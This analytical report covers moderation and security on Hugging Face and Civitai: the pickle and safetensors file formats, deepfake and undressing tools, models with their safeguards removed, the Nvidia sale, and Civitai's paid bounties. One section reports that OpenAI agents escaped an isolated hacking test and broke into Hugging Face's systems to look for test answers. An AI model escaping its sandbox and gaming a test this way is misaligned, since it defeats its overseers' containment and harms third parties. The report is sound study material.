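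In late 2023 Hugging Face made safetensors, a safer format than pickle, the default for saving models in Transformers. Two later studies of repositories with at least about 1,000 downloads a month suggest how much difference this made. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories of any age in March 2025. Those repositories had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, although most were from repositories that also offered safetensors. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

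The 44.9% figure includes old models and the 9.3% figure covers only new ones, so the difference between them does not show a fall in little more than a year. Together they suggest that most developers of new models have stopped using pickle, but that many old pickle files remain. Even among the new models, one pickle file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

### What the scanners find

Hugging Face scans uploaded files because it cannot force everyone to abandon pickle. Its main pickle scanner, PickleScan, grew out of a project by Matthieu Maitre that Microsoft and Hugging Face then developed together. The scanner reads a file's instructions without carrying them out, lists the outside functions they would call, and compares these with lists of safe and dangerous functions. The result appears next to the file on the model's page. Hugging Face also works with security companies such as Wiz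 and pays outside researchers who report flaws. The security companies gain publicity and early knowledge of new attacks, so they have commercial reasons to help protect a free service.

Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's results for 8,859 pickle files in popular new repositories. Hugging Face labelled 5,840 of them safe and 21 unsafe, and advised caution about the other 2,998. Another 685 had no valid result. Users who see a warning on a third of such files will probably learn to ignore it.

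Many of the warnings are also wrong. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. The harmless group appears to include all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe. If so, the strongest label caught no real attacks in this sample. However, attacks are least likely to be found in popular files, and Kellas and colleagues cite several discoveries of malicious models elsewhere on the hub. Both research teams were also presenting their own competing tools, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in existing scanners.

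Scanning is therefore a weaker safeguard than the new safetensors format, because a scanner has to distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones, whereas a safetensors file contains no instructions.

### The breach of July 2026

Hugging Face's own systems had a similar weakness. From July 9 to July 13, 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into part of them. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents escaped and searched Hugging Face's datasets for the test answers, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

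The agents entered through software that processed uploaded datasets and could run code hidden in them. Safetensors had removed that danger from model files, but it did not cover datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the agents had accessed "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials used by its services. The company found no sign that they had altered public models, public datasets, or the software it distributes.

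Hugging Face published this notice on July 16, three days after the attack ended, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI did not know either. It contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI, and realised only on July 20 that its own models were responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI made this public the next day.

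On July 27 Hugging Face released a technical report that ran to 23 pages when Forlini printed it. OpenAI followed with seven bullet points and promised a fuller account later. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that data could have left the company even if the logs show no bulk copying.

Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. It also tightened access to its internal systems. Because the agents had spread through those systems over a weekend, the company changed its alerts to reach staff within minutes on any day. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to its models for security work, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

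That access addressed a problem Hugging Face had run into during its investigation. Its staff had tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because the evidence was full of attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China, on their own computers.

### Why file security did better

Hugging Face may have made more progress on file security than on documentation partly because it has paying customers. A company will hesitate to rent computers or store private models on a hub whose files might infect its network, so Hugging Face has a commercial interest in preventing attacks. Users seem to care less about warnings in model cards. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 662 discussions about 38 popular models by subject. Documentation and example code came up 72 times, but bias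 and content moderation only four times. These discussions were public, however, and business customers may ask for different things in private.

Customer demand cannot be the whole explanation, because the non-profit EleutherAI helped commission the safetensors audit. Business customers also have reasons to want good documentation, since they may have to explain to a regulator or a court what data a model was trained on.

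Automation explains more of the difference. Most developers ignored Hugging Face's offers to convert their files, but after the default changed, they could adopt the safer format without doing anything. Software has also given more models a documentation card and filled in the technical fields. It can block a card from being published if the limitations section is empty. But a developer can satisfy that rule with one vague sentence, while there is no way to adopt the safetensors format only superficially.

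Documentation also requires more of developers than file security does. Hugging Face can convert a stranger's file without knowing anything about the model, and the developer benefits from faster loading. Good documentation takes time, and disclosing training data can expose the developer to lawsuits or help competitors. Hugging Face could pay staff to write more cards like the 42 in Liang and colleagues' experiment, but they could not list training data that a developer had kept secret.

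## Hugging Face: rules on harmful models and the sale to Nvidia

Safe file formats protect the person who downloads a model, but not the people its users may want to harm. A model can pass every security scan and still produce racist abuse or fake nude pictures. Hugging Face had no written rule that applied when it had to decide what to do about a notorious model of this kind in 2022. It has such rules now, but researchers and journalists keep finding models and tools on the site that seem to break them.

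### GPT-4chan

In the summer of 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, published a language model he jokingly called GPT-4chan. He had further trained EleutherAI's GPT-J on a public dataset of more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for far-right hatred. In a video, he said that as a prank he had used the model to run a chatbot on the same board, where it posted more than 30,000 times before he shut it off.

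Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in their browser. Gorwa and Veale quote a graduate student who tested it four times with harmless tweets. One reply was a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Several well-known researchers argued that the model had already caused harm or was very likely to, and that it was unethical to expose 4chan's users to the bot.

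Hugging Face's staff discussed the model in the public forum on its page. Three days after the upload, the chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote there that the experiments were "pretty bad and inappropriate". He offered to keep the model up if Kilcher added more warnings about its limits and disabled the browser demo and one-click deployment. Disabling those features would make the model harder to use for people without technical skills.

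The company was still working out how to review such cases. It had no content policy that covered this one, and no moderation department like those of the large social media companies. The staff eventually went further than Delangue had proposed and blocked all access to the model.

Some users disapproved. One wrote that "a model is a tool", meaning that its maker or host should not answer for what others do with it. Gorwa and Veale accept that such a model could have good uses, including research into detecting hate speech. But they point out that a model can do more damage than an offensive post, because someone can connect it to software that publishes its output across the internet.

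When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, it enforced a norm in Coleman's sense. Kilcher had broken none of the site's written rules, but other people claimed a say over his upload, and the staff backed them. The argument was unusually public, since anyone could read the chief executive's first position and see the company abandon it.

### The written rules

Hugging Face has since adopted a content policy that forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors, as quoted in Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. The policy also prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access to them or generate malicious code.

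Gating requires users to accept conditions before downloading a model, which gives the site an option between leaving the model open to everyone and removing it. Like Delangue's compromise over GPT-4chan, it adds an obstacle but keeps the model available. It can discourage casual misuse and record who agreed to what, but it hardly stops someone willing to accept the conditions and ignore them.

Users can report a model through its page, and some reports open a discussion that anyone can read, as Stability AI's complaint about Stable Diffusion 1.5 did. Other users can then question the complaint and the company's response. Public reports suit a dispute between two companies better than a complaint from a woman who has found a model of her own face, because the discussion may lead more people to the model.

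Gorwa and Veale describe licences that restrict how models are used as another part of Hugging Face's approach, and call this kind of moderation creative but potentially unsustainable. The loss of those restrictions as people pass models on supports Gorwa and Veale's doubt that the approach can last. They also found that model hubs largely regulated themselves, because the main laws on online platforms and on AI did not clearly cover them.

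The rules have not kept prohibited material off the site. Transformer found dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. One model's description referred to a film released when the actress was 15. Users had also moved some models of real people from Civitai, which no longer allowed them.

### AI Forensics' tests of image tools

The most systematic check of the rule on sexual content is *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), from the European non-profit AI Forensics. It examines Spaces, which are small, free applications that let people try a model in a web browser without installing anything. Hugging Face runs Spaces on its own infrastructure, so it can switch off a harmful one, which it can't do with a model that someone has downloaded.

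On June 25, 2026, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task. They then used a language model, GLM-5.2, to look for safeguards in the code of every Space that produced images or video. Only 3% checked the finished images or videos, and none checked what users typed or uploaded. Most of the Spaces with a check used the safety classifier that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022.

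The 3% figure covers only safeguards that a Space's author had written into its code, so it would miss a model that had learned to refuse certain requests. Bouchaud and Semenzin do not say how many Spaces remained after they excluded those that produced text or sound, and they acknowledge that the language model may have misclassified some.

They therefore directly tested the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant by default. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain six-word request to make the person topless. Seven of the top nine models complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

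The test used only nine models and one prompt, so its result cannot be extended to the whole site. But these models powered the tools at the top of Hugging Face's own ranking, and the researchers didn't try to trick them. A more determined tester might have got the other two models to comply.

To find out what people wanted from such tools, the researchers published their own image-editing Spaces and recorded the requests. The Spaces always returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week, they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. The researchers used Google's Gemma 4 to sort the submissions and checked a subset by hand.

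| Finding | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that were sexual | 73% of all submissions | 790 |
| Requests to undress or sexualise the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Requests that targeted a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Requests involving a recognisable person | 3.6% of all submissions | 39 |

Women made up 95% of the people users wanted to undress or sexualise. Most were not celebrities, though the researchers could not tell how many pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated.

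The share across all image-editing Spaces could be lower than 73%, although Bouchaud and Semenzin regard that figure as a lower bound because they had not presented their Spaces as sexual. To protect privacy, they recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they cannot say how many people sent the requests. Someone who got an error message might have reworded the same request several times. People whom ChatGPT has refused also have more reason to try an unfamiliar tool than people who want to remove a background, who have many well-known tools for that. Still, several hundred requests of this kind in a week is a lot for tools that nobody had advertised.

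The researchers also found posts on Hugging Face that compared undressing services by price and by how well they preserved the victim's face. Volunteers in an open community help each other with reviews like these, but here the reviews were for something the site's own policy forbids.

AI Forensics told Hugging Face about the findings before publishing them and included some of the company's feedback. On August 5, AI Forensics added a technical proposal. The project's web page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), describes a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce non-consensual sexual images. The group ran it on Hugging Face and concluded that automatic detection was technically feasible. Hugging Face already scans uploaded files for malicious code, so checking what its Spaces can do would extend an existing practice.

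*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that within two days of the findings' publication, France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, had referred them to the European Commission, Arcom (the French media regulator) and Pharos (the police service that handles reports of illegal online content).

On June 16, the European Parliament approved a ban on "nudifier" systems, planned to start on December 2, 2026. The ban covers AI systems designed to make non-consensual intimate images and those without reasonable safeguards against making them. Stan reports a concern that a ban on apps will miss the tools on Hugging Face that people can use to build such apps. The wording on safeguards could cover some Spaces, but it is less clear whether the duty would fall on a Space's author, who may be anonymous, or on the company that runs it.

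### Models published without safeguards

Hugging Face's rule on cyberattacks is harder to apply because it depends on what a model was designed for. Many developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and other people then publish versions that no longer refuse. In July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, Transformer, November 11, 2026). In May the public radio station WYSU (2026) counted over 6,000 of one common type of these models, up from about 600 in 2024.

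These models make up about 0.2% of the 2.9 million on the site. Uploaders write the labels, so the count leaves out models whose uploaders did not mention the change, and it may include some that do not work as advertised. But the count has grown tenfold in about two years, probably faster than the hub as a whole.

In early October Hugging Face removed one of them, a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name indicated it was for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader's other unrestricted models stayed online, including a gated version of GLM-5.3 that, according to the uploader, refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

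Stokel-Walker also found models from other uploaders that openly advertised the same forbidden purpose as the first model and were still available. One model's creators claimed that it had written working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not respond when he asked why it had removed one such model and left others. If it removed the first model only because the name stated that purpose, the uploader could satisfy the rule by choosing a different name. The evidence shows that the company sometimes enforces the rule, but not how it chooses which models to remove.

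GitHub drew a similar line in 2021 between research on exploits and direct support for attacks. A host can apply that distinction more easily when it can see an attacker fetching a program from its servers. Hugging Face usually sees only that someone has downloaded a model, and any attack happens elsewhere.

These models' capabilities give some reason for concern. In September Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and found that it could write code to exploit known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request. George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told Transformer that such models were "certainly problematic". Anthropic sells closed models and CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks, so both have a commercial interest in such warnings.

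Defenders of these models say that removing refusals does not give a model a malicious purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing them, considers refusals a form of censorship and says that an altered model becomes only "an answering machine". According to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the article, he also claims that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Weidmann has an interest in this claim too, and there seems to be no survey of who downloads the models.

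Security work is the best example of a legitimate use for unrestricted models. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that they help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. During the July breach, Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to analyse the attackers' commands, and the models refused.

Woodward still thinks free distribution carries obvious risks. Like EleutherAI in 2021, he concedes that withholding a model would not stop the most determined people, who could remove the safeguards themselves. But he says offering finished models to everyone is different. His objection is stronger now that the models can write working attacks.

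Catherine Flick, a professor who works on the ethics of technology, concludes that the benefits do not justify the risks, and adds that nobody can control a model once it is released. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models come to refuse requests, said he felt torn and would like users to be able to adapt a model to their needs without removing nearly all of its restrictions.

A host could take a middle course and give unrestricted models only to people who show they do security research. This would require Hugging Face or the uploader to check who the users are, which is much more work than displaying a page of conditions. It would also exclude hobbyists and independent researchers who have no institution to vouch for them.

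### Nvidia's agreement to buy the company

On September 3, 2026, while these questions were open, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to employees in shares meant to keep them at the company, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator.

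Nvidia is paying $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, about 86 times the company's annual revenue of roughly $150 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*). Investors had valued the company at $4.5 billion in 2023. No buyer could expect to recover that price soon from subscriptions and renting out computers, so Nvidia must expect most of the benefit to come from elsewhere.

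Fortune (2026) explains how Nvidia could benefit from owning Hugging Face. People who download open models usually run them on Nvidia processors. Open models give customers an alternative to the few large companies that keep their models closed, and keep more of the market tied to Nvidia's hardware. Owning the hub could also help Nvidia find users for spare computing capacity that it has guaranteed to pay for.

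Huang promised that Hugging Face would "remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem". Developers will be able to choose their models, software, cloud companies and processors, and will not have to use Nvidia's. The site will continue to host open models from every developer, including Nvidia's competitors.

The announcement is much vaguer about safety than about hardware, where the promises are specific enough for a developer to notice if Nvidia breaks them. It lists safety among the things Nvidia can help improve, and Huang argues that open models help AI to advance safely. He does not mention the content policy, the number of moderators or the handling of reports, and he gives no target that anyone could later use to check whether safety has improved.

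Reactions have focused on the same commercial questions. *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face，开源社区终究逃不过委身巨头的宿命？*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, describes developers' fears that search rankings and default settings will come to favour Nvidia. Some mocked Delangue, who had earlier said he turned down $500 million from Nvidia because he did not want one dominant investor to influence the platform. Huang wrote that Delangue had approached him about the sale.

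Financial analysts were less worried. In *Nvidia*, Morningstar considered model developers unlikely to leave unless Nvidia carelessly used the hub to favour its own products.

In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control over an important channel for distributing AI. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not its focus, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). Nvidia answered that Hugging Face would work with other cloud and chip companies. Such an inquiry is meant to protect competition, and the reported questions do not concern harmful models.

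The sale needs regulators' approval before it can close, and on December 4, 2026, Nvidia was still aiming for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

### Growth, revenue and the new owner

Hugging Face was already a commercial company when Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan. By Stanciuc's totals, it had raised about $160 million before its 2023 funding round. The events of 2022 therefore show how a small company with investors behaved, and are not evidence of how the site was run before it raised money.

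Growth partly explains what happened next. In October 2022 the hub had about 75,000 models, few enough for the staff to spend days arguing about one in public. By July 2026 it had 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces. A site of that size needs written rules, and some violations will go unnoticed for a long time.

But growth is a poor excuse for missing the most popular models. AI Forensics found its seven compliant models through the first results in Hugging Face's own ranking. About 1.5% of the site's repositories receive nearly all the downloads, so the company could concentrate on roughly 43,500 models. If a moderator spent fifteen minutes on each, at the $20 an hour that American freelancers charged in the Reddit study, a single review would cost about $220,000. Difficult cases would take longer and new models arrive constantly, but this is a small sum for a company with $150 million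 in revenue. Deciding what the rules mean is probably harder than paying people to apply them.

Revenue may have influenced which problems the company solved first. Malicious files directly threaten its paying customers, while the women in fake nude images are mostly not customers, as was the case with DeepNude on GitHub. Unlike SourceForge with its bundled advertising, Hugging Face does not appear to earn money directly from the harmful tools, although free Spaces help attract people to the site.

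The belief that a model is only a tool could have produced the same result without commercial pressure. Users made that argument in 2022, and Delangue's first proposal would have left GPT-4chan online. Many people in open-source communities would dislike strict moderation even if a charity ran the hub. Without figures for Hugging Face's moderation spending or internal records of how it makes decisions, nobody outside the company can tell how much each motive contributes.

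Nvidia does not yet own Hugging Face, so its ownership cannot explain any of the findings so far. AI Forensics' tests and the count of 6,500 models predate the agreement. The removal in October came a month after the agreement, but there is no evidence that Nvidia had any part in the decision. Hugging Face also has its own reasons to avoid embarrassment while it waits for regulators to approve the sale.

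After the sale, Nvidia will have reasons both for and against stricter moderation. It has a valuable brand, large business customers and enough money to be worth suing, all of which favour stricter rules. But it also profits when more people run more models. The filing for the purchase warns investors that governments might restrict open models, which would affect the platform, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia could respond by keeping dangerous models off the site or by lobbying against the restrictions.

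AI Forensics' tests give a rough baseline. If researchers repeat them a year after the sale closes, with the same selection method and prompt, they can see whether more than 3% of the Spaces have safeguards and whether the leading models still comply. They would have to allow for the European ban, which could change the results regardless of who owns the company.

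## Civitai: paid requests, deepfakes and payment companies

Some of the models of real people on Hugging Face came from Civitai, a hub for image generators. Civitai allowed users to pay one another to make such models until August 2024 and banned the models themselves in May 2025. It tightened its rules under pressure from payment processors and said so at the time, so the effect of money is easier to trace there than on most platforms.

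### From hobby project to funded company

Civitai went online in late 2022, a few months after the release of Stable Diffusion. It showed large sample pictures for each model, so visitors could see what the model did, and it let them rate and discuss models and images. By November 2024 it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026).

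Civitai began with almost no moderation. In January 2023, users on Reddit had to suggest that it publish a privacy policy and a form for copyright complaints. According to Gorwa and Veale, the staff replied that they had copied their terms from a standard hosting contract and that "none of us are lawyers". Another user complained about models of "underage looking girls". Some users expected the site to limit harm, but its staff had few safety practices for investors to weaken.

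Civitai published much more detailed rules in mid-2023. They banned child abuse imagery, sexual violence and hateful content, and allowed pictures of real people only in clothes that would pass a "conservative high school dress code". Amazon's image-recognition service screened every upload. If a model was marked as depicting a real person or a minor, a moderator also had to approve each new picture made with it. But Civitai seems to have relied on uploaders to mark their own models, and someone planning to break the rules had no reason to do so.

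Gorwa and Veale suggest that Civitai may have wanted to improve its reputation while it looked for investors. If so, the search for investors led to the site's first serious written rules. In 2023, Civitai raised about $5 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. That October, the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen published a manifesto that listed "trust and safety" among the things holding technology back, so the firm probably did not press for strict moderation.

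The rules were also more effective against pictures than against models. They banned nude pictures of an actress but allowed a LoRA of her face, which anyone could download and combine with a pornographic model on their own computer. In November 2023 Civitai extended its content rules to every image generated on the site. One user described spending an hour downloading celebrity models in case Civitai deleted them.

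### Buzz and bounties

Civitai has its own currency, Buzz, which it sells at 1,000 per dollar. Users spend Buzz to generate images on the site or to tip each other, and creators receive some when other people generate images with their models. Civitai later let qualifying creators with a paid membership exchange Buzz for a share of a monthly pool of money from the site's revenue. In Civitai's example, a creator who contributed 2% of the Buzz put towards a $35,000 pool would receive $700. People who had shared models for free now had a financial interest in how often others used them.

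In autumn 2023 Civitai introduced bounties, which are paid requests for a model or image. The requester describes what they want, usually adds example pictures, and offers Buzz. Other users submit entries, and the requester rewards one or more. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many early requests were for celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. At least one was for a private person with no significant public presence online.

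Payment matters most in a case like that one. A hobbyist may make a model of a famous actress for fun or for the admiration of other users. A stranger has neither reason to make one of a woman who isn't famous, but may do it for a bounty.

Ghosh and colleagues collected the 4,847 public bounties posted from October 15, 2023 to January 30, 2025. Requesters had awarded a prize in 84% of them. About 62% asked for a LoRA and 30% for images. If its maker shares a LoRA, other people can use it to produce new images long after the requester has paid.

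Bounties for sexual or graphic material paid $6.00 on average and the others $5.30, so someone seeking a custom model had to offer only a few dollars. The bounties totaled about $27,300, plus extra payments that some requesters arranged in the comments. Even so, they can hardly have been an important source of income for Civitai.

### How many requests were explicit

The study gives several answers to this question, because the researchers measured explicitness in different ways.

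| Measure | Share of bounties |
|---|---|
| At least one example image that Civitai rated R, X or XXX | 43% |
| The same, plus bounties that asked for explicit material in other ways | 48% |
| The broader measure, week by week from September 2024 | Over half |
| At least one image flagged by OpenAI's moderation software | 31% of those with images |

The 43% figure relies on Civitai's own ratings. An R rating covers graphic violence as well as partial nudity and adult themes, so not all of these requests were sexual. In 17% of all bounties, at least one image had the most extreme rating, XXX.

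Image ratings miss requests that show a harmless picture but ask for something explicit in the text. To find these, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4.1 the titles, descriptions and images of the 2,752 bounties that the ratings had classed as safe. This raised the share to 48%. In an earlier check on 150 bounties, the model's choices agreed well with those of a human annotator. The researchers used only one annotator to limit people's exposure to disturbing images.

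Both percentages are averages for the whole period, so they don't show the steady rise within it. Explicit requests passed half of the weekly total by September 2024 and kept growing. The researchers leave open whether users' tastes changed, the technology improved or people were reacting to moderation.

OpenAI's software gave a lower figure mainly because it was less likely to flag images that Civitai rated R. The two systems agreed on 77% of bounties, and on 84% when the researchers treated R as safe. Civitai therefore labelled images more strictly than OpenAI, even though it hosted far more explicit material.

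### Requests for real people

The researchers confirmed that 323 bounties, 6.7% of the total, requested deepfakes or models that could produce them. Women were the target in 289 cases and men in 31. Most targets were actors, followed by influencers, adult performers, artists and models.

Only 24 of the 323 requests were openly explicit. The other 299 counted as safe for work, but that describes the request, not how the requester used the result. The 24 may be an undercount because GPT-4.1 refused to process very explicit images. For bounties Civitai had already rated as explicit, the researchers could therefore search only the titles and descriptions for real people.

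Four requesters said the person in the pictures was themselves or their spouse. One of them did not say that the woman was his wife until other users had questioned the ethics of his request. Civitai had no procedure for checking such a claim, and the woman had no way to confirm or deny it.

Civitai's main safeguard was a notice on bounties that involved a real person. The notice allowed only safe-for-work images and non-commercial use, even though the bounties offered money, and included instructions for the person depicted to request removal. It appeared on 85.6% of the safe-for-work deepfake requests but on only 58.3% of the explicit ones. The second figure is based on only 24 requests, but the ten without the notice were all plainly against Civitai's rules.

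In August 2024 Civitai banned all bounties for real people. Users kept posting them, and Ghosh and colleagues still found both safe and explicit examples on the site when they wrote their paper.

One employee could have read every request, so the number of requests does not explain this failure. Users posted about ten bounties a day, and fewer than five a week were for deepfakes. The most active fifth of requesters posted 56% of the deepfake bounties, and Civitai could have checked those accounts first.

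### Whether the rewards caused the problem

Wagner and Cetinic blame the site's incentives. Users could reward creators with Buzz and vote for models to appear in Civitai's online generator, and both systems favoured whatever attracted the most attention. Civitai also ran a "celebrity-creator leaderboard", which ranked people who made models of real individuals. Those individuals included many who were hardly celebrities, such as YouTubers and Instagram users who might be unable to afford to have fake pornography of themselves removed from the internet.

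By January 2025, Civitai had flagged 33,804 add-ons, about 15% of the total, as imitating a real person. Wagner and Cetinic used three language models to work out who was being imitated from the add-ons' names and tags, and identified 8,243 people after discarding uncertain cases. Among the women, adult performers were the second-largest group after actors.

Wagner and Cetinic see Civitai as a variant of the decline Doctorow describes, in which the platform's rewards drive the damage. Their data cannot show how much the rewards contributed. Another study they cite put explicit images at 56% of uploads in October 2023, up from 41% in January. The first bounties in Ghosh and colleagues' data also appeared that October, so much of the rise came before anyone could post a bounty.

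Hobbyists' tools also contributed. People who train a LoRA need a caption for each picture, and most use software to write the captions. Among popular models whose captioning software Wagner and Cetinic could identify, more than 70% were trained on captions that used the vocabulary of Danbooru, an anime image board with many sexually explicit tags. Volunteers had built these tools, and the use of this vocabulary would have spread even without Buzz.

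The leaderboard is harder to excuse in this way, because Civitai chose to build it and could have removed it without giving up any technology that users needed for other work. The rewards probably did not create the demand for sexual images and deepfakes, but by offering them Civitai showed creators that it valued the people who met that demand.

### A computing supplier leaves

The first commercial pressure on Civitai came from a supplier, OctoML, which ran the site's image generator on rented Amazon servers in 2023. That December, 404 Media published leaked internal messages in which OctoML staff said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography".

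Civitai introduced two safeguards on the day the investigation appeared, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. The first blocked requests that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms, though it missed some celebrities. The second automatically steered the generator away from depicting children whenever a request had a mature theme. Civitai had applied this second safeguard to more than 1.4 million images by that evening, so it could evidently have acted sooner.

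OctoML then added its own filter against sexual images and soon afterwards stopped working with Civitai. Civitai told users to complain to OctoML and said it was looking for a provider "who believes in the open source way". Within a day or so it said it had found a candidate and that sexual images might return the next day. OctoML's departure did not make Civitai give up sexual content because another company was willing to supply the same service, but payment processors were much harder to replace.

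### The bans of 2025

Civitai says that in January 2025 payment processors told it to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. Civitai did not describe this ultimatum until October, and the processors have not published their own account.

On April 23 Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, including diapers and hypnosis. It also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped people from earning money with it, as reported in 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In its public announcement, Civitai mentioned scrutiny from regulators, legislators and the public, but in a later article about its safety work, it wrote that it had needed new content categories that April "to meet the needs of payment processors".

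Civitai lost its card payments despite these concessions. On May 20 the company warned users that its processor would stop serving it on May 23. An update to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) says the processor left a day early without warning. Users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

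On May 22, the day the card payments stopped, Civitai announced that it was removing all models and images of real people, including fully clothed ones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said the company had to finish the removal that week. No new processor had signed a contract yet.

Civitai still refused to remove sexual content in general, and this refusal was expensive. The number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September, according to Civitai (2025). The company tried gift cards and cryptocurrency in place of ordinary card payments.

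Civitai's competitors faced the same pressure. In July, Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models, citing payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Users who wanted to move to another large commercial hub therefore had fewer options.

### One company, two sites

Civitai solved its payment problem by separating sexual from non-sexual content. In October 2025 it turned Civitai Green, which had been a filtered view of the main site, into a separate platform that accepted cards but allowed no sexual material. It also stopped people from spending Blue Buzz, the free credits that users earn through activity, on sexual images.

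The company said some people had used free Buzz to test harmful requests against its safety systems, and that charging would discourage them. This may be true, but the change also satisfied the payment processors and meant that users needed Buzz they had bought, or earned from paying users, to get sexual images.

Civitai was openly resentful, telling users that it was tired of "begging for permission" and wanted a network of independent communities that no payment processor or government could shut down. In Coleman's terms, the enforcement was external, and the announcement gives little sign that the company had come to share the processors' objections.

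In April 2026 Civitai made its main site safe-for-work and moved sexual content to a second site, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. The second site accepts only cryptocurrency, according to Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a competitor's advertisement. If that is right, card companies have lost most of their direct control over the part of the business they objected to, though they could still threaten the main site.

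The two sites still share some models. Since early November 2026, creators have been able to give a shared model a different title, description and cover on each site, so it can look respectable on one even though its files, downloads and reviews are the same on both. Civitai's software checks the text and cover of the safe-for-work listing for mature content.

Users can also still pay for requests through bounties, and in November Civitai added a service for hiring creators directly. The company holds the customer's Buzz until the customer accepts the work, then releases it to the creator 48 hours later. At launch it charged no fee for this or for moderation. Nobody has yet repeated Ghosh and colleagues' count for the new service, so the share of its requests that are for deepfakes is unknown.

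Civitai also rewards some volunteer moderation with Buzz. In a game called Knights of New Order, players vote on how explicit images are. A player at the basic paid rank earns a quarter of one Buzz per correct vote, so 4,000 correct votes earn 1,000 Buzz, the amount a dollar buys. Such small rewards backfired in Gneezy and Rustichini's second experiment, but the game's ranks and competition may motivate players more than the Buzz does.

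### Where the banned models went

Users began saving copies of the models of real people before Civitai deleted any. They organised on Discord in early May 2025 and worked faster once the company announced the ban on real people. By July they had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without consent but not models of real people as such. The company did not answer the reporter's questions.

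Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so the ones found on Hugging Face were at most about a tenth of the total. Others may have been on other sites or on users' own computers. But people who had not saved a model could no longer come across it while browsing Civitai or run it on the site's generator. This probably stopped some casual users, although nobody has measured whether people made fewer deepfakes afterwards.

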